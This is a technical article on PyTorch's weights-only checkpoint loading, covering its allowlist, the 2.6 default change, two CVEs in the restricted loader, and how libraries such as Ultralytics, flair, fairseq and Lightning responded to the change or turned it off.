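| `weights_only=False` | One call to `torch.load` | Any callable |
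| `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` | Every call that does not set `weights_only` itself | Any callable |
| `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` | Every call, even one with `weights_only=False` | Only callables on the allowlist |

`add_safe_globals` and `safe_globals` differ only in how long the permission lasts. Once a program has added a function with `add_safe_globals`, loading any later file can call that function with arguments taken from the file. A program that opens one trusted file and then many untrusted ones is better off with `safe_globals`.

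The last two are environment variables, which a user sets outside the program. PyTorch offers them for people who can't edit the code that calls `torch.load`, perhaps because it is inside a library they installed. A company can set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to override libraries that have turned the new default off, but files that need the unrestricted loader will then fail to load.

The new default does not apply when a program passes its own pickle module to `torch.load`. Such code keeps the old behavior even if it never sets `weights_only=False`, so a user might not notice the exception.

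The least safe remedy in the error message is also the easiest. A user can add `weights_only=False` without knowing what the refused callable does, while using the allowlist requires judging each callable. The Stable Diffusion web UI had the same problem in 2022, when its warning about a suspicious file included the option for skipping the check. Still, users got no message at all before PyTorch 2.6, so the refusal at least shows them that a file contains something unusual.

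### A refused NumPy scalar, from error to fix

Suppose a training script records a model's best accuracy as a NumPy scalar, a single number in one of NumPy's own types, and saves it in `run.pt` with the state dict. On screen the number looks like any other, so the script's author may not know that it is a NumPy object. Pickle stores it as a call to a NumPy function named `scalar`, with two arguments: a description of the number type, called a dtype, and the bytes of the number. With NumPy 1.26 and a number of type float32, loading the file goes as follows:

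1. The user calls `torch.load("run.pt")`. The machine reaches the name `numpy.core.multiarray.scalar`, which is not on the allowlist, and stops with an "Unsupported global" error.
2. The user calls `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("run.pt")`, which lists the refused names in a file without executing it. The list has two entries, `numpy.core.multiarray.scalar` and `numpy.dtype`.
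3. Both are ordinary parts of NumPy and the user trusts the file, so the user passes them to `add_safe_globals` and tries again.
4. The machine now accepts both names and calls `numpy.dtype` to create the description of the number type. It then reaches a BUILD instruction for the new object, whose class is `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType`. This class isn't on the list, so the machine stops again.
5. The user adds `np.dtypes.Float32DType`, and the file loads.

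The second error occurs even though the user has already allowed everything on the list from step 2. That list contains only names written in the file, and `Float32DType` is not one of them because the object is created only when `numpy.dtype` runs. PyTorch's documentation uses this case to warn that its listing function can miss types. The class has a different name in NumPy versions before 1.25, so a fix copied from someone with another version may fail.

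The function's own name can also fail to match. NumPy 2 moved the function from `numpy.core` to `numpy._core`, so a file saved with an earlier version contains the old name. For such files, `add_safe_globals` also accepts a pair of the function and the name used in the file.

The script's author could have prevented this by converting the accuracy with `float()` before saving, because an ordinary Python number needs no callable. But that only helps with new files. Someone who downloads an old one has to either allow three callables to recover one harmless number or turn the protection off with one argument. Some libraries turned it off for all their users.

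### From option to default

PyTorch introduced weights-only loading as an option in version 1.13, released on 28 October 2022, five weeks after Hugging Face published the first safetensors package. For the next two years, programs used the restricted loader only if their authors enabled it. PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation for version 2.2 still lists `weights_only=False` as the default.

From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that weights-only loading would become the default. In November 2024 the developers merged pull request 137602, which made the change in the nightly builds, PyTorch's daily test versions. *BC-Breaking Change* ("BC" stands for backward compatibility), the announcement by mikaylagawarecki, asked users to report problems and tag the author. The stable release followed on 29 January 2025, when PyTorch (2025) called the new default an "important security improvement measure"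 and acknowledged that it would break existing code.

PyTorch took 27 months to go from offering weights-only loading as an option to making it the default. Hugging Face took about 13 months to go from supporting safetensors in transformers to saving in it by default, but old files remained readable after that change. PyTorch's change made `torch.load` reject some files that it had loaded for years, which is a good reason for a longer warning period.

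The main reason mikaylagawarecki gave for the switch was that pickle is "inherently unsafe", which had been true since PyTorch began. The announcement included a recent example, in which an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, attacked model training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into checkpoints.

The ByteDance case involved an insider and the company's own files. Most warnings about pickle concern downloads from strangers, and people often assume that their own organization's checkpoints are safe. A weights-only default in the loader protects against malicious files from either source, whereas a scanner on the Hub does not check a company's internal checkpoints. The default would not have stopped everything the intern did, since the checkpoints were only one of the methods, and PyTorch promised only an incremental improvement in safety when it announced the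 change.

The maintainers expected the change to affect three groups of files differently:

- State dicts made up of plain tensors would load as before.
- Whole models, saved as Python objects, would fail, and their users would need `weights_only=False`.
- Files with NumPy arrays, special tensor classes or other objects would need additions to the allowlist, one after another, with the error messages as a guide.

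For the second group, following the advice means giving up the protection. A whole model can involve dozens of classes, some from the author's own code, and allowing each one would be tedious. A user with such a file is no safer than before version 2.6, though they must now choose the unrestricted load deliberately. They can then save the model's state dict to a new file to avoid the problem from then on.

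The announcement also recommended TorchFix, a tool that finds calls to `torch.load` with no explicit `weights_only` setting. Developers could use it to find the calls that the switch would affect, then either test them with the restricted loader or set `weights_only=False` on all of them to keep the old behavior.

### What the restricted loader does not prevent

PyTorch describes weights-only loading as narrowing the opportunities for an attack, and it lists the limits of this protection. The first is that it doesn't prevent denial of service, so a file can still crash a program or use up the machine's resources. This is a nuisance for someone who opens a model at home, but it could take down a website that opens files from its users.

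The second is memory corruption, which occurs when a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Much of PyTorch is written in C++, where such an error can overwrite unrelated data and sometimes let an attacker take control of the program. The developers try to prevent memory corruption during weights-only loading but say it "might still be possible".

Memory corruption can also happen after a file has loaded correctly. PyTorch gives the example of a sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only some values and their positions. A program may load the values and positions as two ordinary tensors and later combine them into a sparse tensor. If a position lies outside the sparse tensor, the program may read or write the wrong memory. Safetensors would not prevent this, because it can store the same faulty positions. The program has to check them before using them.

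PyTorch described the limits of weights-only loading in its security policy and documentation on 27 October 2025, in a change by Mikayla Gawarecki. By then the feature had been available for three years, and one serious flaw in it was already public.

### Two flaws in weights-only loading

The first flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code on the victim's machine even if the program had set `weights_only=True`. The CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025), published on 18 April 2025 in the main public catalogue of software flaws, lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, pointed out in GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) that PyTorch's official documentation had treated this setting as safe, so people were using it to protect themselves.

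PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw 11 weeks before it became public. That version also made weights-only loading the default, so no stable release had both that default and the flaw. The flaw removed protection only from people who had chosen weights-only loading on an older version. Everyone else on those versions was using the unrestricted loader, which runs code by design.

Hugging Face responded by making transformers require PyTorch 2.6 or later to open pickle files. On older versions, transformers does not call `torch.load`, even with weights-only loading. The requirement does not apply to safetensors files, because transformers opens those without `torch.load`. Users who could not upgrade PyTorch could therefore no longer load pickle-only models through the library's usual functions, which gave them a new reason to want safetensors copies.

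A user who had to stay on PyTorch 2.1.2 tried to copy ten changes from version 2.6 into it, including the new default, and ran into a series of errors. The user described the problem in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a discussion on PyTorch's developer forum. Someone replied that backporting to such an old version didn't make much sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, which they shouldn't do in general.

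Opening only trusted files is sound advice for anyone who can follow it, but the Hub exists so that people can use models from strangers. The advice also does little to support relying on weights-only loading in old PyTorch versions, since people who open only trusted files have little need for a restricted loader.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, affected all versions before 2.10.0, including those that used the restricted loader by default. The CVE Program's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (27 January 2026) describes a bug in the restricted unpickler that let a crafted checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. The flaw is rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, but on an older version of the scale than the first flaw, so the two ratings are not strictly comparable.

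PyTorch had warned of possible memory corruption three months earlier. The developers may well have known about this bug when they wrote the warning. The CVE entry links to issue 163105 in PyTorch's repository, and the documentation change has a higher number, 165645. GitHub numbers such items in order, so the issue was opened first.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw. This is weak evidence that neither was exploited, because CISA made the first assessment within an hour of publication and the second after three days.

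A user's protection therefore depends on the PyTorch version as well as the setting:

| PyTorch version | Default loader | State of weights-only loading |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Unrestricted | Not available |
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Unrestricted | Optional, but a file could run code despite it |
| 2.6 to the last release before 2.10 | Weights-only | First flaw fixed; a file could still corrupt memory |
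| 2.10 and later | Weights-only | Both flaws fixed |

PyTorch 2.6 met the requirement in transformers but still had the second flaw. The flaw also affected PyTorch packages from Debian, a Linux distribution that keeps the same version of a program for years. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two releases as vulnerable, one with PyTorch 1.13.1 and the other with 2.6.0. Red Hat issued a fix for version 2.25 of its OpenShift AI product.

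Weights-only loading still offers some protection despite these flaws, because an attacker has to find a mistake in the restricted loader, and each fix removes that mistake for everyone who upgrades. But the loader still has to follow pickle's instructions and call real functions with arguments from the file, which leaves more room for error than parsing a safetensors header does.

### Safetensors inside PyTorch

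PyTorch could avoid much of this risk by writing safetensors files itself, and it has moved partway toward doing so. On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and several related projects. The foundation's parent, the Linux Foundation, now holds the trademark and the repository. According to Hugging Face, the two core maintainers of safetensors still run the project day to day, people from other companies can become maintainers through a documented process, and the format stays the same.

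Safetensors is still separate from PyTorch after the move. The Foundation also hosts other separate projects, including vLLM, a program for running language models, and Ray, which spreads work over many machines. The transfer may make it easier for PyTorch to depend on the format, since a single company no longer owns it.

Hugging Face said it was working with the PyTorch team so that safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core" for saving models. Luc Georges, one of the two maintainers, and Lysandre Debut went further in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, calling the project's move to the foundation a step towards a safe format "everywhere by default". The other plans, which included loading tensors directly onto different makers' chips and letting each machine in a group load only the weights it needs, concerned speed and new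 kinds of model.

The first part of the integration came three months later in version 2.13, released in July 2026, which lets `torch.load("foo.safetensors")` recognize the format and return the tensors. Nikita Shulga of Meta wrote the change. Users previously had to install and import a separate library, and PyTorch presents the feature as a way to remove that dependency. Team PyTorch's *Reminder — Call for Features* (2026) listed it as a prototype before the release, and the final announcement labels it unstable, so its behavior may change.

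This feature covers only loading. PyTorch's documentation for version 2.13 still describes both `torch.save` and `torch.load` as using pickle by default. The highlights for version 2.14, released in September, include no change to `torch.save`, and those for version 2.15, released on 28 October, don't mention safetensors or `torch.save` (PyTorch, 2026). The highlights could omit a small change, but a new default format for saving would break enough code that the developers would surely announce it.

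PyTorch has announced that its separate tool for distributed checkpoints supports safetensors. The next opportunity to add support for ordinary saving is version 2.16, which the developers plan to release before the end of the year, according to Simpson's *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (2026).

Changing `torch.save` would be harder than changing `torch.load` was, because people also use `torch.save` for whole Python objects and for tensors that share storage, and safetensors can preserve neither. PyTorch could add safetensors as an option for state dicts, much as transformers did in 2022, but could not make it the default for everything people now pass to `torch.save`. Saving a model the usual way in PyTorch 2.15 still produces a pickle file.

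## Libraries that turned weights-only loading off

PyTorch 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, made weights-only loading the default, and some programs began to fail with an error on model files they had opened for years. Many of these programs called `torch.load` through a library, so the library's maintainers had to decide how to respond. The quickest response was to add `weights_only=False` to the call, which restored the unrestricted loader for every file the library opened. Ultralytics, which develops a popular library of YOLO models, and the maintainers of flair both did this.

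### Saving a whole model object

The shortest way to save a PyTorch model is `torch.save(model, "detector.pt")`. Pickle then writes the network as a Python object, recording the name of its class and its attributes, which include each layer as an object with its own class name. `torch.load` rebuilds these objects and returns a network that is ready to run. The person who loads the file needs the library that defines the classes, but doesn't have to write model code or know the model's architecture or the settings that produced it.

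This suits YOLO well because its models come in several sizes and do different jobs, such as finding objects, outlining them or locating a person's joints. Many users also train them on their own pictures with their own list of objects. One line, such as `YOLO("yolo26n.pt")`, loads any of these models.

Ultralytics' training code saves a `.pt` file as a dictionary whose `ema` entry holds the whole model object, with weights averaged during training. Other entries hold the optimizer state, the training settings and results, the date, the library's version and details of the Git repository. Weights-only loading fails on the model object because its layer classes are not on PyTorch's allowlist. When announcing the new default, mikaylagawarecki noted that loading whole models goes against PyTorch's recommended practice, and told people who still needed to do so to set `weights_only=False`.

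A file that stores whole objects can fail to load even if it isn't malicious, because it depends on where each class was in the code when the file was saved. Ultralytics moved its code from `ultralytics.yolo.utils` to `ultralytics.utils`, so its loader makes Python accept the old names, which older files still contain, while it opens a file. The loader has similar workarounds for classes from YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, and for file paths, since a model saved on Linux may contain a type of path object that Windows can't create. It has no workaround for models trained with the original YOLOv5 code. In the error message, Ultralytics advises users to train a new model or use an official one.

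To stop saving whole objects, a library needs a configuration file that describes the network and a class registry, code that turns the names in that file into permitted classes. Ultralytics already has versions of both. A description in YAML, a plain text format, gives the type and arguments of each layer, and a function called `parse_model` builds the network from it and rejects anything that isn't a network layer. When a user starts training from a `.pt` file, the library takes the YAML description from the loaded model, builds a new network and copies the weights across. However, the description is stored inside the pickled object, so the library has to load the pickle to get it.

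The registry also has to be strict. An Ultralytics configuration can specify a layer's activation function with a snippet of Python such as `nn.SiLU()`. Running the snippet with `eval` would execute any code an attacker put there, so the text file would have the same problem as a pickle. Ultralytics instead parses the snippet and accepts only classes from PyTorch's `nn` module with fixed arguments.

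Someone still has to re-export the old weights by opening each file with the unrestricted loader one last time, saving its state dict in the new form and checking that the model still works. Ultralytics can do this for the models it publishes, but not for those on its users' disks.

### Ultralytics' optional safe mode

Ultralytics seems to have turned weights-only loading off before it became PyTorch's default. Its library calls `torch.load` through its own function, and an older copy of that function on Hugging Face sets `weights_only=False` "to avoid warnings". Anyone using that copy would have seen neither PyTorch's advance warnings about the change nor the error that followed it.

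People who called `torch.load` directly could still get loading errors. In *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user had added one NumPy function to the allowlist, but PyTorch still rejected `best.pt`, the name Ultralytics gives to the best checkpoint of a training run. The user had named the result `state_dict` and may not have known that such a file can contain much more than a state dict.

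The current documentation from Ultralytics gives a different reason for the setting, which is that the new default "rejects full model checkpoints". In June 2026, with version 8.4.67, Ultralytics added an alternative. Users who set the environment variable `ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD=true` get weights-only loading with an allowlist made for YOLO files:

1. The library asks PyTorch for the names in the file that are not on the default allowlist.
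2. It looks these names up in PyTorch's layer code and in its own model code. With a few exceptions, it accepts only classes of network layers and models.
3. It replaces names from older versions with the classes that do the same job now.
4. It adds the accepted classes to the allowlist and loads the file with `weights_only=True`. If the file refers to anything else, loading fails.

The first version was too strict and refused some YOLO11 and YOLOv8 models because their files use `getattr`, the function behind many of the Hub's false alarms. Ultralytics fixed this two versions later by having the loader supply a substitute for `getattr`. The substitute can fetch parts of network classes and a few fixed settings, and raises an error for anything else. A scanner can't make this substitution because it doesn't control how the file loads, so it can only allow or flag `getattr` by name.

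The developers then ran into problems with speed and with programs that load several models at once. PyTorch checks the allowlist many times while loading a file, and a list of 660 entries nearly doubled the loading time of a file that needed only 20. PyTorch's temporary permission, `safe_globals`, also failed when two parts of a program loaded models at the same time, because the first to finish removed entries that the other still needed. Ultralytics' *New Release* for version 8.4.126, in August 2026, describes the solution. The library now adds only the entries that a file needs and leaves them in place until the program ends, which cut the overhead of restricted loading by about 40% in affected cases. But any later weights-only load in the same program also accepts those classes.

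More seriously, the safe mode needs PyTorch 2.6 or later. On older versions, the code switches to the ordinary unrestricted load without warning, so someone who set the variable for protection could have none and not know it.

Ultralytics has also changed the files it writes. It says that training checkpoints from version 8.4.95 onward leave out objects used to calculate the training loss, and NumPy numbers that weights-only loading may reject. The company presented this as safer loading for jobs on its Platform, a cloud service for labeling data, training models and running them. The August release notes also mention the Platform's machines, which suggests that Ultralytics cares most about weights-only loading where it opens other people's files on its own computers.

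Ultralytics still had its safe mode off by default on users' computers in November 2026. The company says in its release notes that keeping the mode optional avoids disrupting people with "custom or forked architectures". The safe mode would block these models because their layers are defined in neither PyTorch's code nor Ultralytics' own.

### Flair's one-week fix

Flair's maintainers released version 0.15.1 on 5 February 2025, a week after PyTorch 2.6. The release notes list a fix to model loading "for compatibility with PyTorch 2.6" (Flair, 2025). Kellas and colleagues found that Flair's loading function explicitly disables weights-only loading, and they attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users. Users had been unable to open models that worked the month before, and a week was probably too short for a more ambitious fix.

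Flair's official files are simpler than YOLO's. The scan result for Flair's *ner-multi*, a 1.72 GB model that finds names of people and places in five languages, lists six callables. Three rebuild tensors and ordered dictionaries, and PyTorch allows these by default. The only one from Flair is `flair.data.Dictionary`, a class that maps pieces of text or labels to numbers.

The code for flair's language models is similar. It reads a state dict and settings such as the number and size of layers from the file, builds a new network from the settings and copies the weights in. Flair therefore already avoids saving these models as whole objects. To drop pickle, it would mainly need to store the model's dictionary as text. Even with pickle, the maintainers could have added a handful of names to the allowlist instead of turning weights-only loading off.

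Older flair files and those from other people would be harder to cover with an allowlist. Hugging Face lists 19 callables for one flair model, including whole embedding objects (the parts that turn words into numbers), NumPy arrays and classes from gensim, a separate library for word vectors. It lists 17 for another upload, including the class of the optimizer that trained the model. A short allowlist would have let people load the current official models, but not files like these.

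With weights-only loading turned off, users get no restriction at all. Kellas and colleagues give the example of `ner-english-fast`, a flair model with more than a million downloads. The Hub marks some of its imports as suspicious, and flair's loader turns PyTorch's protection off, so the user has to decide whether the warning matters. The researchers established that the model was harmless by comparing its operations with flair's source code by hand, which hardly anyone will do before trying out a model.

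A year after that decision, HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) listed the unrestricted load in flair's language-model code as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-3071, and rated it 8.4 out of 10. Esteban Tonglet of HiddenLayer confirmed that a file could run any code when flair opened it by making one that displayed a harmless message. HiddenLayer emailed the maintainers on 11 December 2025 and again on 12 February 2026, and mentions no reply. It published the report on 26 February, when the latest version of flair was still affected.

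HiddenLayer dates the vulnerability back to flair 0.4.1, which is much older than weights-only loading. For most of the time since that release, flair loaded models the same way as other PyTorch programs. It has differed from them since 2025, when PyTorch made weights-only loading the default and flair turned it off.

Removing `weights_only=False` alone would not make flair safe. *CVE-2026-76843 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that the packages for versions 0.15.0 and 0.15.1 contain another loader, for clustering models, which passes the file's contents to Python's `pickle.loads`. PyTorch's setting does not affect that function.

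### Fairseq and other projects without a maintainer

Unlike Ultralytics and flair, which could publish a new version, fairseq has users who depend on a release that nobody updates. Fairseq is an older Meta toolkit for translation and speech models. Its checkpoints hold a state dict and the training settings, and some also contain fairseq's own objects. The files for HuBERT, a speech model that many voice programs use, include fairseq's `Dictionary` class, so weights-only loading fails on them.

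Fairseq 0.12.2 came out in June 2022, four months before PyTorch introduced weights-only loading, so its code could not have set the option. It uses the default of whichever PyTorch version is installed. A project that requires fairseq 0.12.2 and accepts any recent PyTorch could therefore break on a new computer while still working on an old one, with the same code and checkpoint.

Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion, a program that makes a recording of one person's voice sound like another's, failed at a call inside the fairseq package, so its developers couldn't fix the problem by editing their own code. In *Pytorch>=2.6 fix*, they replaced the published fairseq package with a fork, a modified copy, from another developer's GitHub account and added `weights_only=False` where the program loads the voice the user picked.

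Both changes have drawbacks. The project file refers to the fork's main branch rather than a fixed version, so people who install the program may get whatever code is in the fork that day. The second change affects voice models, which users can get from anywhere, although the known problem was with fairseq's files. Without this change, the restricted loader would still have opened any voice model that contains only tensors and plain settings.

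The libraries could have stayed on PyTorch 2.5 instead of turning weights-only loading off, but that version has a flaw that lets files run code even in weights-only mode.

Other projects failed in the same way. YOLOv6 is separate from Ultralytics, and its loader called `torch.load` without setting `weights_only`. In the forum thread *converting a custom yolov6 model pt file to a blob*, a user who wanted to run a YOLOv6 model on a camera got the "Weights only load failed" error from YOLOv6's code. Users of Bark, which generates speech, and COMET, which scores machine translations, had the same problem.

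Coqui, the company behind the speech library Coqui TTS, closed in early 2024, and people who continued with its code made opposite choices about weights-only loading. A repository at Vanderbilt University contains commits for both choices. The commit *Load weights only in torch.load* adopts the restricted loader and drops `hubert.pt` from the files that the library downloads for Bark. Another commit, *Fix*, adds `weights_only=False` to the library's general function for opening model files.

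FastSAM is a model that outlines objects in images. A copy on Hugging Face includes old Ultralytics code with the `ultralytics.yolo` names, and this bundled code doesn't get the company's later fixes. Users can switch to the current Ultralytics library, which also supports FastSAM.

Nobody has converted most abandoned models to safetensors. In principle, anyone can re-export the weights, but they need a working installation of the old code and a way to check that the new file gives the same results. Only the owner can replace the original, so an outsider can only publish a second copy, which people may not find or trust. Hugging Face's conversion service couldn't convert many of these files because it required the filename that transformers used.

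PickleBall, a tool from Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a library's source code to work out which classes and functions its models need, then allows only those when a file loads. It requires neither the maintainer's help nor new model files. In their test, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, including `ner-english-fast`, and blocked all 84 malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to loading time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, but the tool would still protect fairseq's users far better than `weights_only=False`. It resembles what Ultralytics later built by hand for YOLO.

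### ONNX Runtime and TorchRL

ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models in the ONNX format, moved towards weights-only loading. In April 2026, onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* changed two of the repository's tools that read PyTorch checkpoints. One helps convert Google's T5 language model, and the other resumes training runs with a script from NVIDIA. The developers made the change because an attacker might swap a file on someone's disk or persuade an operator to resume from a malicious checkpoint.

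In May, *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls* (adrianlizarraga, 2026) set `weights_only=True` in the last two calls in the onnxruntime repository that lacked it. One loads optimizer and scheduler states, and the other is in a test. According to the description, the direct risk in this code was low, and consistency was a motive for the change. If every call sets the option, a reviewer can spot a new one that doesn't.

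This was much easier than what Ultralytics or flair faced. The T5 tool, for instance, loads a state dict, which PyTorch designed weights-only mode for, so there was no model object to replace and no class to register. The developers had little evidence that every old checkpoint would still open. The only test listed in the April change checks that the edited files are valid Python, which doesn't involve loading a model.

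The gain in security was modest too, because recent versions of PyTorch already restrict such calls by default and the restriction in older versions had a serious flaw. The new code mostly protects older installations from simple attacks, and protects installations where an environment variable has turned the default off.

TorchRL is PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). According to PyTorch's *load_checkpoint*, it loads checkpoints in its newer "unified" format with the weights-only restriction by default, but loads legacy ones without it for compatibility. Existing users can still load their old checkpoints, and the number of files that need the unrestricted loader should fall over time. But if the loader detects the format from the file, an attacker can write a malicious file in the legacy format, and the restriction would then protect only people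 who set `weights_only=True` themselves.

### Trusted files and strangers' files

The maintainers have a reasonable case for turning weights-only loading off. They made the official models and know what is in them, so refusing to load them doesn't protect users. Users often depend on a particular file for a product or experiment, and few can judge whether a list of Python classes is safe. PyTorch's error message lists `weights_only=False` as an option for files from a trusted source, and maintainers consider their own models trusted.

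When a library's loading function sets `weights_only=False`, the setting applies to every file the function opens, whatever its source. Ultralytics' loader also accepts a web address, and it downloads the file and opens it in the same way. Flair's loader opens models that other people have uploaded to the Hub. PyTorch's developers meant the person loading a file to decide whether to trust its source. When a library sets `weights_only=False` internally, that person isn't asked to decide, and may assume that a recent version of PyTorch is protecting them.

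A library could turn off weights-only loading for its own files alone. Ultralytics' loader already has a list of official filenames, which it uses to re-download damaged copies. Filenames are easy to fake, so the loader would have to check each file against a published checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Users would still need an exception for models they trained themselves, but they know where those files came from.

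Turning the restriction off in February 2025 was a defensible way to get people working again. Keeping it off is harder for Ultralytics to defend now that the company has a restricted loader for its own models. Turning that loader on by default would mainly inconvenience people with custom layers, who are the users most able to change a setting. Flair's maintainers would have more work, though their current official files need few extra classes. For now, someone who downloads a YOLO model from a stranger has to know to set `ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD` and check that they have PyTorch 2.6 or later.

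## Training checkpoints that hold more than tensors

Ultralytics' `.pt` files contain optimizer state and training settings because its training code writes these files during a run. Most training programs save such checkpoints at regular intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Training checkpoints have moved away from pickle more slowly than finished models. Nearly all of their contents are tensors, which safetensors can hold, but programs still use pickle because of the small part that isn't tensors.

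### What a program needs to resume training

A program that reloads only the weights can go on training, but it won't continue the same run. Alauda's *Checkpointing and Resuming TrainJobs*, a user guide for a computing platform, warns that the optimizer then starts from zero and the model's error shows a kink at that point.

The optimizer adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages, called moments, for every weight. The first is of recent gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error, and the second is of their squares. During the run, a scheduler raises or lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments. Random-number generators determine, among other things, the order of the examples.

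| State | Contents | Usual form in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The state dict | Tensors |
| Optimizer moments | Two numbers for each weight | Tensors |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate and decay rates | Plain values |
| Learning-rate schedule | Step count and current rate | Plain values, sometimes a custom object |
| Random-number states | Separate states for PyTorch, Python and NumPy | A tensor, a tuple of whole numbers and a NumPy array |
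| Data position | Batches or tokens seen so far | Plain values, sometimes a data loader's own objects |
| Hyperparameters | The settings that created the model | Plain values or configuration objects |
| Callbacks | State of add-on code, such as the best score so far | Whatever the add-on's author chose |

Weights-only loading accepts plain values, which are numbers, text, and lists or dictionaries of these. But if even one object needs a callable outside the allowlist, the whole file fails to load.

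### The sizes of the parts

A program that trains a model with 16-bit weights often also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and applies its adjustments to that copy, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse for small adjustments. In bfloat16, for example, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 again.

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB of 16-bit weights

7 billion × 4 bytes = 28 GB for the master copy

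7 billion × 4 bytes × 2 = 56 GB for Adam's two moments

14 + 28 + 56 = 98 GB

Running the model requires only the first 14 GB. The other 84 GB are useful only for training, but they are also plain arrays of numbers.

Everything besides the weights and optimizer state takes up very little space. In one checkpoint on the Hub from a run with 32 processes, the weights take up 323 MB and the optimizer state 647 MB. Each process also saved a 15.9 kB random-number file, and the run's settings take up another 5.5 kB. These 33 files total about 514 kB, or 0.05% of the checkpoint. Files of the same size would make up about 0.0005% of the larger model's 98 GB.

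Moving this remainder out of pickle takes programming time and brings little gain in storage or loading speed, because the remainder is so small. Faster loading, which persuaded many Stable Diffusion users to switch to safetensors, is therefore no incentive here.

### The Hugging Face Trainer

The Trainer, the training program in transformers, writes each checkpoint as a folder, with the weights in safetensors and the step count in a JSON file. It saves the optimizer state, the schedule, the random-number states and the run's settings in separate pickle files.

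Weights-only loading works for the files the Trainer reads when it resumes training. In the 32-process run, `optimizer.pt` refers to four callables, all of which PyTorch allows by default. The random-number files also refer to NumPy functions, and transformers adds the ones it needs to the allowlist while it opens them.

The settings file, `training_args.bin`, would fail. It holds a `TrainingArguments` object, and loading it requires classes from both transformers and Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for training on several devices. The Trainer doesn't read this file when it resumes a run, because the script that restarts the run supplies the settings again. People mainly use the file to look up how the model was trained, and a text file would work just as well for that.

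Before version 5 of Transformers, a malicious `rng_state.pth`, one of the small files in a checkpoint, could run code when the Trainer resumed on a PyTorch version below 2.6, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail* (2026). On those PyTorch versions, the function meant to extend the allowlist did nothing, and the call to `torch.load` didn't set `weights_only`, so PyTorch used its unrestricted loader.

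According to Transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, every other `torch.load` call in the same source file already had the `weights_only=True` restriction. The fix added it to the call in `_load_rng_state`, which Hugging Face's rule that transformers opens pickle files only with PyTorch 2.6 or later evidently didn't cover. On older versions of PyTorch, the loader will now probably reject safe random-number files too, because nothing adds NumPy's functions to the allowlist there.

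Accelerate also has its own function for saving a run, which by default saves models as safetensors and everything else with pickle. One user could not reload an optimizer because its saved state included a `ListConfig`, a list type from the configuration library OmegaConf. A `ListConfig` looks like an ordinary list when printed, but an ordinary list would have loaded. The user probably didn't save it deliberately, and the same is probably true of the NumPy scalar that breaks so many old files.

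### PyTorch Lightning

PyTorch Lightning, a library that runs the training loop for the user, saves the entire state in one `.ckpt` file. Lightning AI's *Saving and loading checkpoints (basic)* lists the contents, which include the state dict, all optimizers and schedulers, the callbacks, the data module (the code that supplies the examples), the progress of the training loops, and the hyperparameters of the model and data module. Users can also add anything they like, such as the `my_cool_pickable_object` stored in the documentation's example.

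Weights-only loading works or fails depending on what the user saved in the checkpoint. A checkpoint whose hyperparameters are numbers and strings can load, but one with an OmegaConf configuration fails. Because everything is in one pickle, the user can't load the weights either. The Trainer saves separate files, so a bad settings file doesn't affect the others.

Lightning passed `weights_only=False` to PyTorch in its general loading function, so PyTorch's new default in January 2025 did not reach people who loaded checkpoints that way. A contributor, matsumotosan, proposed a change in August. Letting users choose when they loaded a finished model was easy, but resuming with `Trainer.fit` was harder, and matsumotosan (2025) set out three options:

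- add a `weights_only` argument to `fit` and to the related functions for validation, testing and prediction;
- restrict every load, and tell users who need the old behavior to set an environment variable;
- add one argument for the whole `Trainer` object, which would not allow different choices for different calls.

The maintainer Borda thought the new arguments were the cleanest solution but preferred the environment variable, because there would be many arguments and their use would be "marginal". The project chose the arguments anyway and merged the change on 7 November 2025. According to PyTorch Lightning's *pypi lightning 2.6.0*, Lightning now uses PyTorch's default. Version 2.6.1 added the same argument to the loading functions of Fabric, Lightning's lower-level toolkit, according to PyTorch Lightning's *pypi lightning 2.6.1*.

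*Expose weights_only for loading checkpoints with Trainer, LightningModule, LightningDataModule*, by matsumotosan, Detlefsen and colleagues, made an exception for checkpoints from a web address, keeping `weights_only=False` as their default. This exception is backwards for security, since a file from the internet is more likely to come from a stranger than one on the user's own disk. A debugging message recommends the restricted mode for untrusted sources, but most users never see it. An earlier draft of the change restricted these downloads too.

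Some projects restored the old behavior, as flair's maintainers had. Three weeks after the merge, developers at ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting center, added `weights_only=False` to Anemoi, its framework for building forecasting models. They noted that Lightning 2.6.0 had forced them to set it explicitly. A user's copy of a popular template for Lightning projects got the same edit that day.

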